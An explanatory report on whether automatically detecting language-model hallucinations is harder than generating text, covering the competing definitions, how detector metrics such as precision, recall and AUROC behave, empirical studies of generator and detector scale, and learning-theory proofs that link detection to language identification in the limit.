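# Is detecting AI hallucinations harder than generating text, and does scale change the answer?

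## What the question asks and how detection is measured

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Gemini, write by predicting one small piece of text at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Their text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. A hallucination is fluent, plausible output that is false or, if the model was given a source text, unsupported by that source. People can't check everything these models write, so researchers have built automatic detectors, many of which are also language models. In this report, the generator is the model being checked, and the detector is the system that decides whether an output is a hallucination.

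*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with about 600 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each date has the right format and would look plausible in a biography, so a reader without access to the records could detect an error only because the three answers disagree.

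In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether automated detection is "inherently difficult" or will become easier as models improve. They proved that detection is harder than generation in one formal setting, where a detector that learns from true statements alone will usually fail even though a generator can succeed. Kalai and colleagues, however, call producing valid text "in some sense harder" than answering yes-or-no questions about validity. The two results are compatible because the groups mean different things by detection and by "harder". Neither result includes model size as a variable.

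### False relative to what

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what it is compared with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might call it true. According to the paper, the term began in machine translation, where it meant translations unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation it covered even true statements that the document did not support, and it later came to mean false claims about the world. The definition matters for detection because a detector can check a summary against the source it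 was given, but needs another source to check a birthday.

Researchers also disagree about whether answers such as "I don't know" count as hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, and found that only 35% define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did. An "I don't know" asserts nothing false, so it is not a hallucination under the definition above. It is also easy to detect, so a test that counts it as a hallucination inflates the detector's score. Published scores may be inflated in this way, since Kim and colleagues found that existing detection methods flag expressed uncertainty more often than confident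 errors.

### Judging a statement and certifying a model

Most experiments give the detector a single output to judge. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, defines this task formally. Given a question and an answer, the detector should return 0 if the answer agrees in meaning with a truthful response and 1 if it does not.

Karbasi and colleagues give the detector a much larger task, which is to decide whether the model ever hallucinates. If *K* is the set of all true statements and *G* is the set of everything the generator can produce, the detector must decide whether *G* lies wholly inside *K*. This branch of theory calls a set of statements such as *K* a "language", and each language in a known collection represents one possible world. The detector sees true statements one at a time, without knowing which world they come from.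 It succeeds "in the limit" if its verdict is correct from some finite step onwards, however late that step comes. In their toy example, the statements are numbers and the true ones are the even numbers. A generator that produces the multiples of four never hallucinates, but one that produces the multiples of three does, because 3 is odd.

No finite number of true outputs can prove that a model never hallucinates, although a single false one proves that it does. Judging one statement is trivial under the same rules. A detector can call the statement false until it appears among the true examples, and call it true from then on. The examples eventually include every true statement and never include a false one, so the verdict is right in the limit. This method is useless in practice, because a user can never tell a false statement from a true one that has not appeared yet. It also fails for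 a generator with infinitely many possible outputs, because at every step infinitely many of them have not yet appeared among the examples.

A proof that certifying a model is impossible therefore leaves open how well a detector can judge a single answer. A developer who wants to promise that a product never invents anything needs the certificate, but a patient reading a medical answer only needs to know whether that answer contains a hallucination. An intermediate task, which Karbasi and colleagues leave to future work, is to decide whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a tolerable level.

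### Four meanings of "harder"

Karbasi and colleagues use "harder" to mean harder to learn. Their detector has unlimited computing power and can check whether any given statement is true in any given candidate world, but it lacks the data to determine which world is the actual one. A task can be unlearnable even if a program exists that performs it perfectly, because the data don't identify that program.

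A task is uncomputable if no program can do it correctly for every input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. So no detector can correctly judge every claim of the form "this program never stops", whatever its training data. Other tasks are computable but would take impossibly long. Kalai and colleagues mention questions that ask a model to decrypt a message, and they list this computational hardness as a cause of hallucination separate from statistical causes, such as facts too rare in the training data to learn.

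"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares error rates when it calls generation harder than checking. Under its bound, a model's rate of invalid outputs is at least about twice the rate at which a classifier built from that model mislabels statements as valid or invalid, up to some correction terms. Both rates could be small, so the bound does not imply that either task is impossible.

When experimenters call detection hard, they usually mean that detectors score badly on a test. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 language models on finding errors in responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and all 12 did much worse than human experts. The models are old now, and the result holds only for the models, errors and instructions tested. Just listing the "error" option first in the prompt raised the share of errors that the detectors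 caught by 16% with one wording and 27% with another, averaged over models and tasks.

A larger model is still limited by a proof of uncomputability, or by a proof that already assumes the detector has unlimited computing power. Different data can help in the second case, since Karbasi and colleagues also prove that detection becomes possible once the examples include statements labelled as false. Error rates and test scores can change with scale, but the direction depends on which model is growing.

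### Which model grows

A company can scale up only the generator, by replacing its chatbot with a larger one and keeping its old checking system, or only the detector, by keeping the chatbot and buying a larger checker. In self-detection, where a model checks its own answers, the generator and detector grow together because they are the same model.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the generator and the detector separately. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, in both roles, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning with known answers. They measured a model's strength by how often it solved the problems over 64 attempts at each. As the generators got stronger, the detectors caught a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers. Stronger detectors generally judged better, but the relationship was linear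 only on problems of medium difficulty.

The two changes have opposite effects on detection, so a result for one case does not carry over to another. Even if bigger detectors catch more errors in a fixed collection of old outputs, bigger models may not catch more of their own errors, since those errors may also have become harder to spot. A drop in detection on newer generators doesn't prove that self-detection is getting worse, because the detector in that comparison stayed the same. In self-detection, a misconception that the model picked up in training can also cause both the wrong answer and the wrong verdict on it.

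### Kinds of detector

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether an output contains an error. A trained classifier is a model fitted to examples labelled correct or incorrect. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the generator's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Comparing repeated answers means asking the generator the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning sign. A check against documents compares the output with an outside source, such as Wikipedia or the database Wikidata; the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) calls this grounded fact-checking.

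These methods need different kinds of access to the generator. Li and colleagues sort their detectors into those that need only the generator's text, those that also need the probabilities it assigned to its words, and those that need its internal states as well. Someone who can reach a commercial model only through a text interface cannot run a probe on it.

They also miss different errors. Comparing answers would probably have caught the invented birthdays. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a well-known method of this kind, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They acknowledge that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. It catches errors that change with the random seed, which they call "confabulations". Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly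 the opposite, errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question.

### Measuring a detector on 100 outputs

Take a generator that has produced 100 outputs, 20 of them hallucinations, and a detector that flags 25.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Error recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations, 15 out of 25, or 60%. Precision depends on the generator as well as the detector, because it falls when hallucinations become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

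Any one of these figures can mislead. In one of the tests by Kamoi and colleagues, 62.9% of the responses contained errors. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, acting as detector, had a precision of 100% and an error recall of 6.8%, so everything it flagged was wrong, but it missed more than nine errors in ten. Llama 2 70B had an error recall of 83.2%, but its precision was 62.4%, close to the 62.9% expected from flagging responses at random. The F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, is 12.7 for GPT-4 and 69.9 for Llama 2, so Llama 2 scores much higher even though its flags carried almost no information.

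Plain accuracy has a similar weakness. The detector in the table classifies 85 of 100 outputs correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would classify 80 correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on hallucinations and on correct outputs, separates the two more clearly, at 81% for the detector in the table and 50% for the one that never flags anything.

Many detectors return a score instead of a verdict, and the user sets the threshold for flagging an output. Researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of these detectors, which is the probability that the detector scores a random hallucination as more suspect than a random correct output. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, it ranks 1,050 pairs correctly, ties on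 500 and ranks 50 incorrectly. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.81, the same as the balanced accuracy. AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, which makes comparisons between generators easier, but a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare.

Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Li and colleagues and Kamoi and colleagues treat a hallucination or error as the positive case, just as a positive medical test means disease. Zhou and colleagues treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "true negative rate" is error recall. The detector in the table has a "true positive rate" of 75% under one convention and 87.5% under the other.

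Finally, the result depends on how outputs are labelled as hallucinations, and this can change it more than the choice of detector does. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested several detectors that researchers had often evaluated with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. One of them scores how improbable the generator's own words were. On the same answers by a Mistral model to questions from Google searches, this detector's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers for meaning. GPT-4o-mini's grades were closer to those of human annotators. In a sample of 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, its precision in identifying wrong answers was 74%, against 40% for ROUGE. The same paper counts refusals as hallucinations, whereas Li and colleagues leave them out, so the two papers' AUROC figures may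 not be comparable even for the same detector.

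## Detection learned from true statements alone

Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is harder than generation when the detector learns only from true statements. A program trained on encyclopaedias and textbooks is roughly in this position, because they contain many facts and very few errors marked as errors. The proof links detection to the older problem of working out which language a list of examples comes from. Mathematicians have known since 1967 that no method solves that problem in general.

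### The rules of the game

The proof treats detection as a game between the detector and an adversary, an imaginary opponent who controls everything the detector does not. Both know a collection of candidate languages, *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on, one for each possible world. The collection can be infinite but must be countable, meaning its members can be put in a numbered list. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the true language *K*, and also fixes *G*, the generator's set of possible outputs. It then lists the members of *K* one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. It must eventually list every member and can never list a false statement.

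After each example, the detector outputs a verdict on whether *G* ⊆ *K*, meaning that everything the generator can produce is true. It can check whether any statement belongs to *G* or to any given language on the candidate list, but it can't check *K* specifically because it isn't given *K*'s position on the list. It gets no feedback on its verdicts. The detector succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some point on.

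A collection "allows detection" if a single detector wins for every choice of *K*, every *G* and every order of listing. This is a worst-case standard, so when the theorem rules detection out, every detector loses to some choice the adversary could make, but a detector might still win against nearly all the others.

### Naming a language and generating from it

Mark Gold (1967), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, studied a game with the same kind of list but a different task. After each example, the learner must name *K* by its number, and its guesses must be right from some finite step onwards. Gold proved that no learner can do this in general, even for the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

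Dana Angluin (1980), in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages From Positive Data*, worked out exactly which collections of languages allow identification. Each language *L* in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members such that no other language in the collection both contains the whole set and lies entirely inside *L*. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared among the examples, a learner can guess *L* without the risk that the correct answer is a smaller language inside it.

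This is enough because a learner that knows the tell-tales can eventually identify *K* by always guessing the first language on the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. After finitely many steps, *K* meets both requirements. Any earlier language that lacks some member of *K* is ruled out when the adversary lists that member. If an earlier language is strictly larger than *K*, its tell-tale can't fully appear, because *K* would then contain the tell-tale while being strictly smaller, which Angluin's condition forbids. Only finitely many languages come before *K* on the list, so the guess eventually settles on *K*.

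Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's game but gave the learner an easier job. It no longer has to name *K*. At each step it only has to produce a member of *K* that the adversary has not yet listed, and it succeeds if it always does so from some finite step onwards. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages. (The languages have to be infinite because otherwise the learner would run out of new things to produce.)

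One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples shows how a learner can generate from a language that it can't identify. The candidates are all the infinite arithmetic progressions of integers, some running upwards from a starting point and some running in both directions. If the examples include 10 and 13, then 16, 19 and 22 must belong to *K*, whichever progression *K* is. The learner can keep producing correct numbers this way forever. But they show that an adversary can keep any learner from settling on the right progression, because the adversary can always make the list look as though the progression starts at the lowest number seen so far, and then add a lower one.

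The general algorithm cannot simply generate from the first language on the list that contains all the examples seen so far. If a strict superset of *K* comes before *K* on the list, no example will ever rule out that superset, and the generator may produce false statements forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by preferring smaller languages. At step *t*, their algorithm discards any of the first *t* languages that lack one of the examples. A remaining language is "critical" if it lies inside every earlier remaining language, so each critical language contains the next. *K* becomes critical after finitely many steps and stays critical, because the examples eventually rule out every earlier language that doesn't contain *K*. The algorithm generates from the last critical language, which by then is either *K* or a subset of *K*, so every new statement it produces is true.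 It never identifies which of the nested languages is *K*, and it may end up producing only a narrow part of *K*.

A generator can thus limit its output to a smaller set of statements when it is unclear how large the set of true statements is, but a detector has to judge whatever set *G* the adversary gives it.

The guarantee for generation depends on the collection being countable. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, constructed an uncountable collection for which an adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. Requiring countability is a mild restriction in practice, because any collection whose languages each have a finite description, such as a grammar or a computer program, is countable.

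### Why detection is possible exactly when identification is

The main theorem of Karbasi and colleagues is that a countable collection allows detection if and only if it allows identification. They prove it by showing how to turn an algorithm for either task into one for the other.

Suppose first that an identification algorithm exists. The detector passes it the examples and takes the algorithm's current guess for *K*. At step *t*, the detector checks the first *t* statements in some fixed ordering of all possible statements. It answers "hallucinates" if the generator can produce one of them that isn't in the guessed language, and "does not hallucinate" otherwise.

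After finitely many steps, the guess is right and stays right. From then on, if *G* lies inside *K*, the search finds no false output, so the verdict is correct. If *G* contains a false statement, that statement has some position in the ordering, so the detector finds it once *t* is large enough. If a generator's only false output is the billionth statement in the ordering, the detector wrongly reports no false outputs until step one billion.

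The other direction is more surprising, and the impossibility result depends on it. Given a detector, the learner can identify *K* by treating each candidate language as if it were a generator and using the detector to check whether it hallucinates. At step *t*, the learner checks the first *t* languages on the list and guesses the first one that contains every example so far and that the detector judges free of hallucinations.

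Neither test would be enough alone. Checking a language against the examples eventually eliminates every candidate that lacks a member of *K*, since the adversary must eventually list that member. This leaves *K* and its strict supersets, which contain every example. A strict superset used as a generator hallucinates because it contains false statements, so a working detector must eventually flag it, but the detector must eventually clear *K*, which generates only true statements.

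In this example, the languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the true language is the multiples of 6. The table gives the results of the two tests after enough steps that no verdict changes again.

| Candidate language | Contains all the examples? | Verdict on it as a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 1 | Yes | Hallucinates (produces 1) |
| Multiples of 2 | Yes | Hallucinates (produces 2) |
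| Multiples of 3 | Yes | Hallucinates (produces 3) |
| Multiples of 4 | No, lacks 6 | Hallucinates (produces 4) |
| Multiples of 5 | No, lacks 6 | Hallucinates (produces 5) |
| Multiples of 6 | Yes | Does not hallucinate |
| Multiples of 12 | No, lacks 6 | Does not hallucinate |

Only the multiples of 6 pass both tests. The detector accepts the multiples of 12, because they are all true, but the example 6 rules them out as the true language. The examples can't rule out the multiples of 1, 2 or 3, so the learner needs the detector to reject those.

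The general proof depends on the learner picking the lowest number that passes. Only finitely many languages come before *K*, and each fails one of the tests after finitely many steps, so after some step they have all failed for good. Languages after *K* may still have wrong verdicts at that point, but they don't affect the guess.

A collection that doesn't allow identification doesn't allow detection either, because a working detector would give the learner an identification method that Gold and Angluin proved cannot exist. Detection is therefore harder than generation in that it is possible exactly when a collection meets Angluin's condition, while generation is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages.

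Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detection is impossible for "most" collections, and *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) uses the same word about identification. Neither claim is based on a count of collections. The families of languages that computer scientists usually study, including the regular and context-free languages, fail Angluin's condition, but nobody has shown whether the possible worlds relevant to fields such as medicine or case law also fail it.

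### A collection that allows generation but not detection

To illustrate the impossibility, suppose the statements are integers. One candidate language contains all the integers. The others are *B*₀, *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, where *B*ₙ contains every negative integer and the integers from 0 to *n*. For instance, *B*₂ contains 0, 1, 2 and all the negative integers.

Generating is trivial here because every candidate contains all the negative integers. A generator that prints negative integers the adversary hasn't listed is correct from the first step.

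Now suppose the generator can produce any integer, so *G* is the set of all integers. If *K* is also the set of all integers, the generator never hallucinates. If *K* is *B*ₙ, it does, because it can produce *n* + 1. So the detector has to work out whether the non-negative numbers in *K* go on forever or stop somewhere.

The adversary begins with 0 and then lists −1, −2, −3 and so on, as long as the verdict is "does not hallucinate". If the verdict never changes, the adversary lists all of *B*₀, for which the correct verdict is "hallucinates", and the detector loses. So the detector has to output "hallucinates" at some point. When it does, the adversary lists 1 and then continues with unused negative numbers. Now the list might turn out to be *B*₁, so the detector has to output "hallucinates" again at some later step, and the adversary then lists 2. The game continues in rounds like this,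 each with at least one new negative number.

The detector fails whether or not every round ends. If some round never ends, then *K* is one of the *B*ₙ, so the generator hallucinates, but the detector clears it at every step from some point onwards. If every round ends, the adversary eventually lists every integer, so the generator never hallucinates, but the detector wrongly flags it infinitely many times.

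Waiting for more examples doesn't help the detector. Suppose it outputs "hallucinates" only after 100 examples in a row without a new non-negative number. The adversary can list 100 negative numbers, wait for that output, and then list the next non-negative number. If the detector doubles its waiting time each time this happens, the adversary can double the number of negatives it lists.

The adversary follows the rule that it must choose *K* at the start, even though it seems to choose *K* during the game. The detector is a fixed algorithm, so the adversary can work out all the detector's responses in advance and write down the whole list before the first step. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the same kind of staged list in their proof that nobody can identify the arithmetic progressions.

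In Angluin's terms, the set of all integers has no tell-tale. Any finite set of integers fits inside *B*ₙ for a large enough *n*, and that *B*ₙ is strictly smaller than the set of all integers. So no finite number of examples can confirm that every integer is true. A single statement labelled as false would rule out that possibility, which is why labelled errors change the result.

This one language causes the whole difficulty. Without it, the learner could always guess the *B*ₙ whose *n* is the largest number seen so far, and would be right as soon as the true *n* appeared. Even with it, a detector that always outputs "hallucinates" is right about this generator for every *B*ₙ and wrong only if all the integers are true. So a detector that fails the formal standard may fail in only one of infinitely many possible worlds.

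Whether detection is possible also depends on the generator. If a generator can produce negative numbers and a few non-negative ones, the largest of which is 7, a detector designed for it can output "hallucinates" until a number of 7 or more appears among the examples, and "does not hallucinate" from then on. This is correct in the limit because 7 is true in exactly the worlds where such a number appears. For the generator that prints only negative numbers, which are true in every world, the detector can output "does not hallucinate" from the start. The adversary's strategy, and therefore the impossibility in this collection, applies only to generators with infinitely many non-negative outputs, such as one that can produce every even number.

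### A collection that allows both

The multiples in the table above behave differently. If the examples are 30, 12 and 18, their greatest common divisor goes from 30 to 6 and stays at 6. For any list of the multiples of *i*, the greatest common divisor of the examples never rises, never goes below *i*, and reaches *i* at the latest when *i* itself appears. The learner guesses the multiples of the current greatest common divisor, and this guess is right from some finite step onwards. By the theorem, detection is therefore also possible. The detector checks whether the generator can produce anything that is not a multiple of that divisor. It may give wrong verdicts early on. For example, after 30 and 60 it would flag a generator that prints the multiples of 6, because its guess is the multiples of 30.

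The tell-tale of the multiples of *i* is the number *i* itself. Any language in the collection that contains *i* consists of the multiples of some divisor of *i*, so it contains all the multiples of *i* and can't be a strict subset of them. In the June 2025 preprint of their paper, Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as an example where detection fails. The example is wrong by the paper's own theorem, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

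The mistake is easy to make because each collection has one language that contains all the others, so no true example can contradict it. This language is the set of all integers in the first collection and the set of all positive integers, which are the multiples of 1, in the second. If *K* is the set of all positive integers, the number 1 eventually appears and rules out every other candidate, since none of them contains it. No single number does this for the set of all integers. The deciding factor is whether finitely many examples can ever favour the larger language over the smaller ones inside it.

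### Only infinite output sets are a problem

As described earlier, calling a statement false until it appears among the examples is correct in the limit for any single statement. This method also works for any generator with finitely many possible outputs, whatever the collection. At step *t*, the detector checks the first *t* possible statements and outputs "hallucinates" if the generator can produce one that has not yet appeared among the examples. If all the generator's outputs are true, they all appear after finitely many steps, and the detector outputs "does not hallucinate" from then on. If one of them is false, it never appears, so the detector outputs "hallucinates" at every step once its search reaches that statement.

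The method fails when there are infinitely many outputs, because the adversary can hold back one true output after another, so the detector repeatedly flags a generator whose outputs are all true. The impossibility therefore applies only to infinite output sets, and not to all of them, since the generator of negative numbers is an exception.

A real language model has a finite output set because its answers have a maximum length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. A reference work could not realistically list all the true ones, so it is reasonable to treat the set as infinite. This also fits how a detector would be used, since a useful one has to judge statements that it has never seen.

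A different problem arises if *G* includes everything a model could produce. Language models normally assign a nonzero probability to every possible next token, so a model that samples from these probabilities could, in principle, produce any string, including false ones. The correct verdict on such a model would always be "hallucinates". The question is interesting only if *G* means something narrower, such as the answers a model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

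### What the other assumptions change

The game has no prompts and treats the generator as a set of statements, whereas people usually ask a model a question and want to know about the answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their generation result to prompts. At each step, the adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the learner has to complete it to a new member of *K*. Their proof requires every prompt to have arbitrarily long completions in every candidate language, so it excludes questions that have no true answer in some possible world. For detection, the theorem still applies if one treats a question and its answer as a single statement, so the lack of prompts doesn't seem to be what makes detection impossible.

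The examples also contain no errors, and every true statement eventually appears. Real training text has errors and gaps, and it doesn't take much of either to break the methods above. If a stray 7 gets into a list of the multiples of 6, the greatest common divisor drops to 1, and the detector accepts every generator from then on. If the list leaves out everything except the multiples of 12, the divisor never falls to 6, and the detector flags a generator that is always right. Panigrahi and colleagues list several recent papers on generation from noisy or incomplete examples. Assuming complete, error-free data makes the impossibility result for detection stronger, since no detector succeeds even with perfect examples, but it makes the positive result less useful in practice.

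According to Karbasi and colleagues, techniques from *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) extend their result from an adversary who chooses the worst possible order to examples drawn at random. This matters because nobody arranges the internet to fool a detector. Random sampling doesn't remove the basic difficulty if the detector doesn't know the probabilities. In the example with the integers, the next non-negative number might be so rare that it takes a million draws to appear, and until then the list looks the same as it would if that number were false.

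More computing power can't help with the impossible cases. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that Gold's negative result holds for any rule that turns examples into guesses, including rules that no computer could carry out. The result extends to detection because a working detector would yield a working identifier.

Finally, the detector has no deadline for reaching the correct verdict, which matters even for collections that allow detection. Every finite collection allows identification and therefore detection. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of two languages, one containing all strings and the other only the strings of even length. Suppose the generator can produce every string. However many even-length strings the adversary has listed, either language could still be the true one, and the generator hallucinates only if the true language is the even-length one. The best the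 detector can do is output "hallucinates" until an odd-length string appears, if one ever does, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

For a finite collection of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can always be right after a certain number of distinct examples, which can be calculated from the collection alone. The calculation considers every group of candidate languages that have only finitely many strings in common, and finds the largest number of strings that any such group shares. Once the generator has seen more examples than that, the languages that still contain all of them must share infinitely many strings, and it can safely produce any of these. For example, if two languages share only five strings, six distinct examples are enough to tell them apart. In the collection with strings of even length, the generator needs no examples, since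 it can produce strings of even length. So even when both tasks are possible, a detector may never be able to determine that it has seen enough examples, although a generator can.

For the question of scale, the most important assumption is that the list of candidate languages is fixed. A detector with extensive prior knowledge of the world can rule out many candidates before receiving any examples, which can make detection possible where it would otherwise be impossible. In the integer example, if the detector's prior knowledge excluded every number above 1,000, only finitely many candidates would remain.

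Knowing how facts fit together can help in the same way. If the statements are all about birthdays, and every possible world gives each person exactly one, then no world's set of true statements can lie strictly inside another's. Two different worlds must disagree about someone's birthday, so each contains a date that the other lacks. The true examples therefore rule out every wrong candidate without any help from a detector, and Angluin's condition holds automatically. One true birthday for Adam Kalai shows that the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for him are false. The detector still can't judge dates for people whose birthdays don't appear in its examples. If some people have no birthday on record, one world's true statements can again lie inside another's, and the guarantee no longer holds.

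## Detection with labelled errors, and generation that must be broad

Detection becomes possible again if the detector also sees false statements marked as false. In Karbasi and colleagues' modified game, the adversary lists every possible statement, not only the members of *K*, and correctly labels each as true or false. The adversary still chooses the order, but every statement must appear at some finite step. They prove that under this rule, detection is possible for every countable collection of languages (Theorem 2.3).

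The proof is short. At each step, the detector checks whether the generator can produce any of the statements labelled false so far. If it can, the detector outputs "hallucinates", and otherwise it outputs "does not hallucinate". If the generator can produce only true statements, none of them is ever labelled false, so the verdict is right from the first step. If the generator can produce a false statement, the adversary must list that statement at some finite step, and the verdict is right from then on.

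In the earlier example with the integers, the true language was either the set of all integers or one of the sets *B*ₙ, which stop at *n*, and the generator could produce any integer. If the true language is *B*₂, the detector outputs "does not hallucinate" until a number above 2 arrives with the label "false". If the true language is all the integers, no such label ever arrives, and the detector is always right. Holding back the next true number doesn't help the adversary, because missing numbers don't affect this detector's output.

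### A detector that only waits

The detector in this proof ignores the true statements and never uses the list of possible worlds, so it would work equally well for an uncountable collection of worlds. It never raises a false alarm and changes its verdict at most once. But it recognises an error only after someone has labelled that exact statement, so its verdict "does not hallucinate" means only that nobody has labelled any of the generator's errors yet. If someone has labelled 3 July false as Adam Kalai's birthday, the detector can flag a generator that produces 3 July, but not one that produces only 15 June.

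A better detector would use the labels to rule out possible worlds. Gold proved in 1967 that a learner who eventually sees every statement with its label can identify the true language in any countable collection. The learner guesses the first language on the list that is consistent with all the labels so far. Any wrong language earlier on the list differs from *K* on some statement, and the label on that statement eventually rules it out. In the integer example, the label "false" on 3 leaves only *B*₀, *B*₁ and *B*₂, so every larger number must be false too. The better detector can then flag a generator that prints 100, 200, 300 and so on, whereas the waiting detector needs a label on one of those numbers.

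Both detectors are right in the limit, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. Nor does it show how well a detector can generalise from a few thousand labels, which is what matters to a developer who has to pay for them. *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that, for identification with labelled examples drawn at random, the probability of naming the wrong language can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows. But the constants in this bound depend on the unknown distribution of the examples, so a developer cannot use it to work out how many labels to buy.

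Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples detection needs and whether it still works when some labels are wrong. A single wrong label can make the waiting detector fail. If someone marks a true statement as false, the detector permanently flags every generator that can produce that statement.

### Are labelled errors necessary?

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" for detection, but their first theorem implies that this is true only of collections that fail Angluin's condition. True statements alone are enough for the multiples, complete birthday records and any finite collection.

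When true statements are not enough, other kinds of information can replace labelled errors. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues in which the learner also sees traces of how a machine computes its acceptance of each example. These traces make identification possible even for families such as the regular languages, which a learner cannot identify from examples alone. Any identification method can be turned into a detector, so the traces would also make detection possible without labelled errors.

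However, labelled errors may not help if the supply is incomplete. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) proves that identification remains impossible in general for a learner that sees only some of the negative examples. That learner has a different target from a detector, but the integer example can be adapted to show the same for detection. Suppose the possible statements also include fractions, which are false in every possible world, and an adversary labels all the fractions false but never labels a false integer. The detector then receives infinitely many labelled errors, but none of them helps it work out whether the true integers stop somewhere.

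Labelled errors help detection only if they include the generator's own errors or rule out wrong worlds. Those collected from an old model may therefore be of little use for detecting a new model's different mistakes.

### Preferences and truth labels

Karbasi and colleagues also present their result as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. The support is weak, partly because the theorem is about a detector, not about training a generator. More importantly, a preference doesn't establish whether an answer is true, since someone may be choosing the clearer of two true answers or the less wrong of two false ones. Preferences would give the detector the labels it needs only if each comparison paired a true statement with a false one, people always preferred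 the true one, and the comparisons eventually covered every statement.

Li, Jiang and colleagues studied a related but weaker signal. Their learner sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one in each pair is true, but not which. Every true statement appears in some pair. If two possible worlds have no true statements in common, the adversary can always pair a statement that is true in one with a statement that is true in the other, so the pairs fit both worlds equally well. A detector then can't distinguish a generator that is always right from one that is always wrong, although a single statement known to be true would be enough to tell them apart.

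They prove that fewer collections allow identification from such pairs than from true statements alone. The same holds for detection, because the earlier argument that turns a detector into an identifier also works with pairs. If a candidate language contains nothing false but lacks some true statement, it fails when that statement appears in a pair, because the language then contains neither member of the pair.

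Pairs can be better than a list of facts if the data contain mistakes. Suppose exactly one statement is false and the learner must find it. Every correct pair contains that statement, so the learner can find it even if finitely many pairs are wrong. But if a list of facts may contain one mistake, the adversary can list every statement, and that list fits every possible world.

### Why generation looked easy

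Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator succeeds because it is allowed to keep to a small, safe part of the true language, such as the negative numbers in the integer example. *On the Limits of Language Generation* gives the extreme case of a model that never hallucinates because it only outputs "I am a language model", which also makes it useless.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas also asked in that paper what happens if the generator must have breadth. In the strictest version, called exact breadth, it must eventually be able to produce every true statement it hasn't seen, and nothing false. They proved that this is impossible for any collection that doesn't allow identification, provided that one can always determine whether the generator can produce a given string. The result covers every generator that writes one token at a time, including today's language models. Charikar and Pabbaraju,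 in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), constructed a collection for which no generator of any kind can achieve breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), then proved that a collection allows generation with exact breadth if and only if it allows identification.

In the integer example, a generator with exact breadth has to either include or omit the next non-negative number. Including it is a hallucination if the number is false, and omitting it is a failure of breadth if the number is true. The generator therefore has to classify the number correctly as true or false, which is the same problem the detector had.

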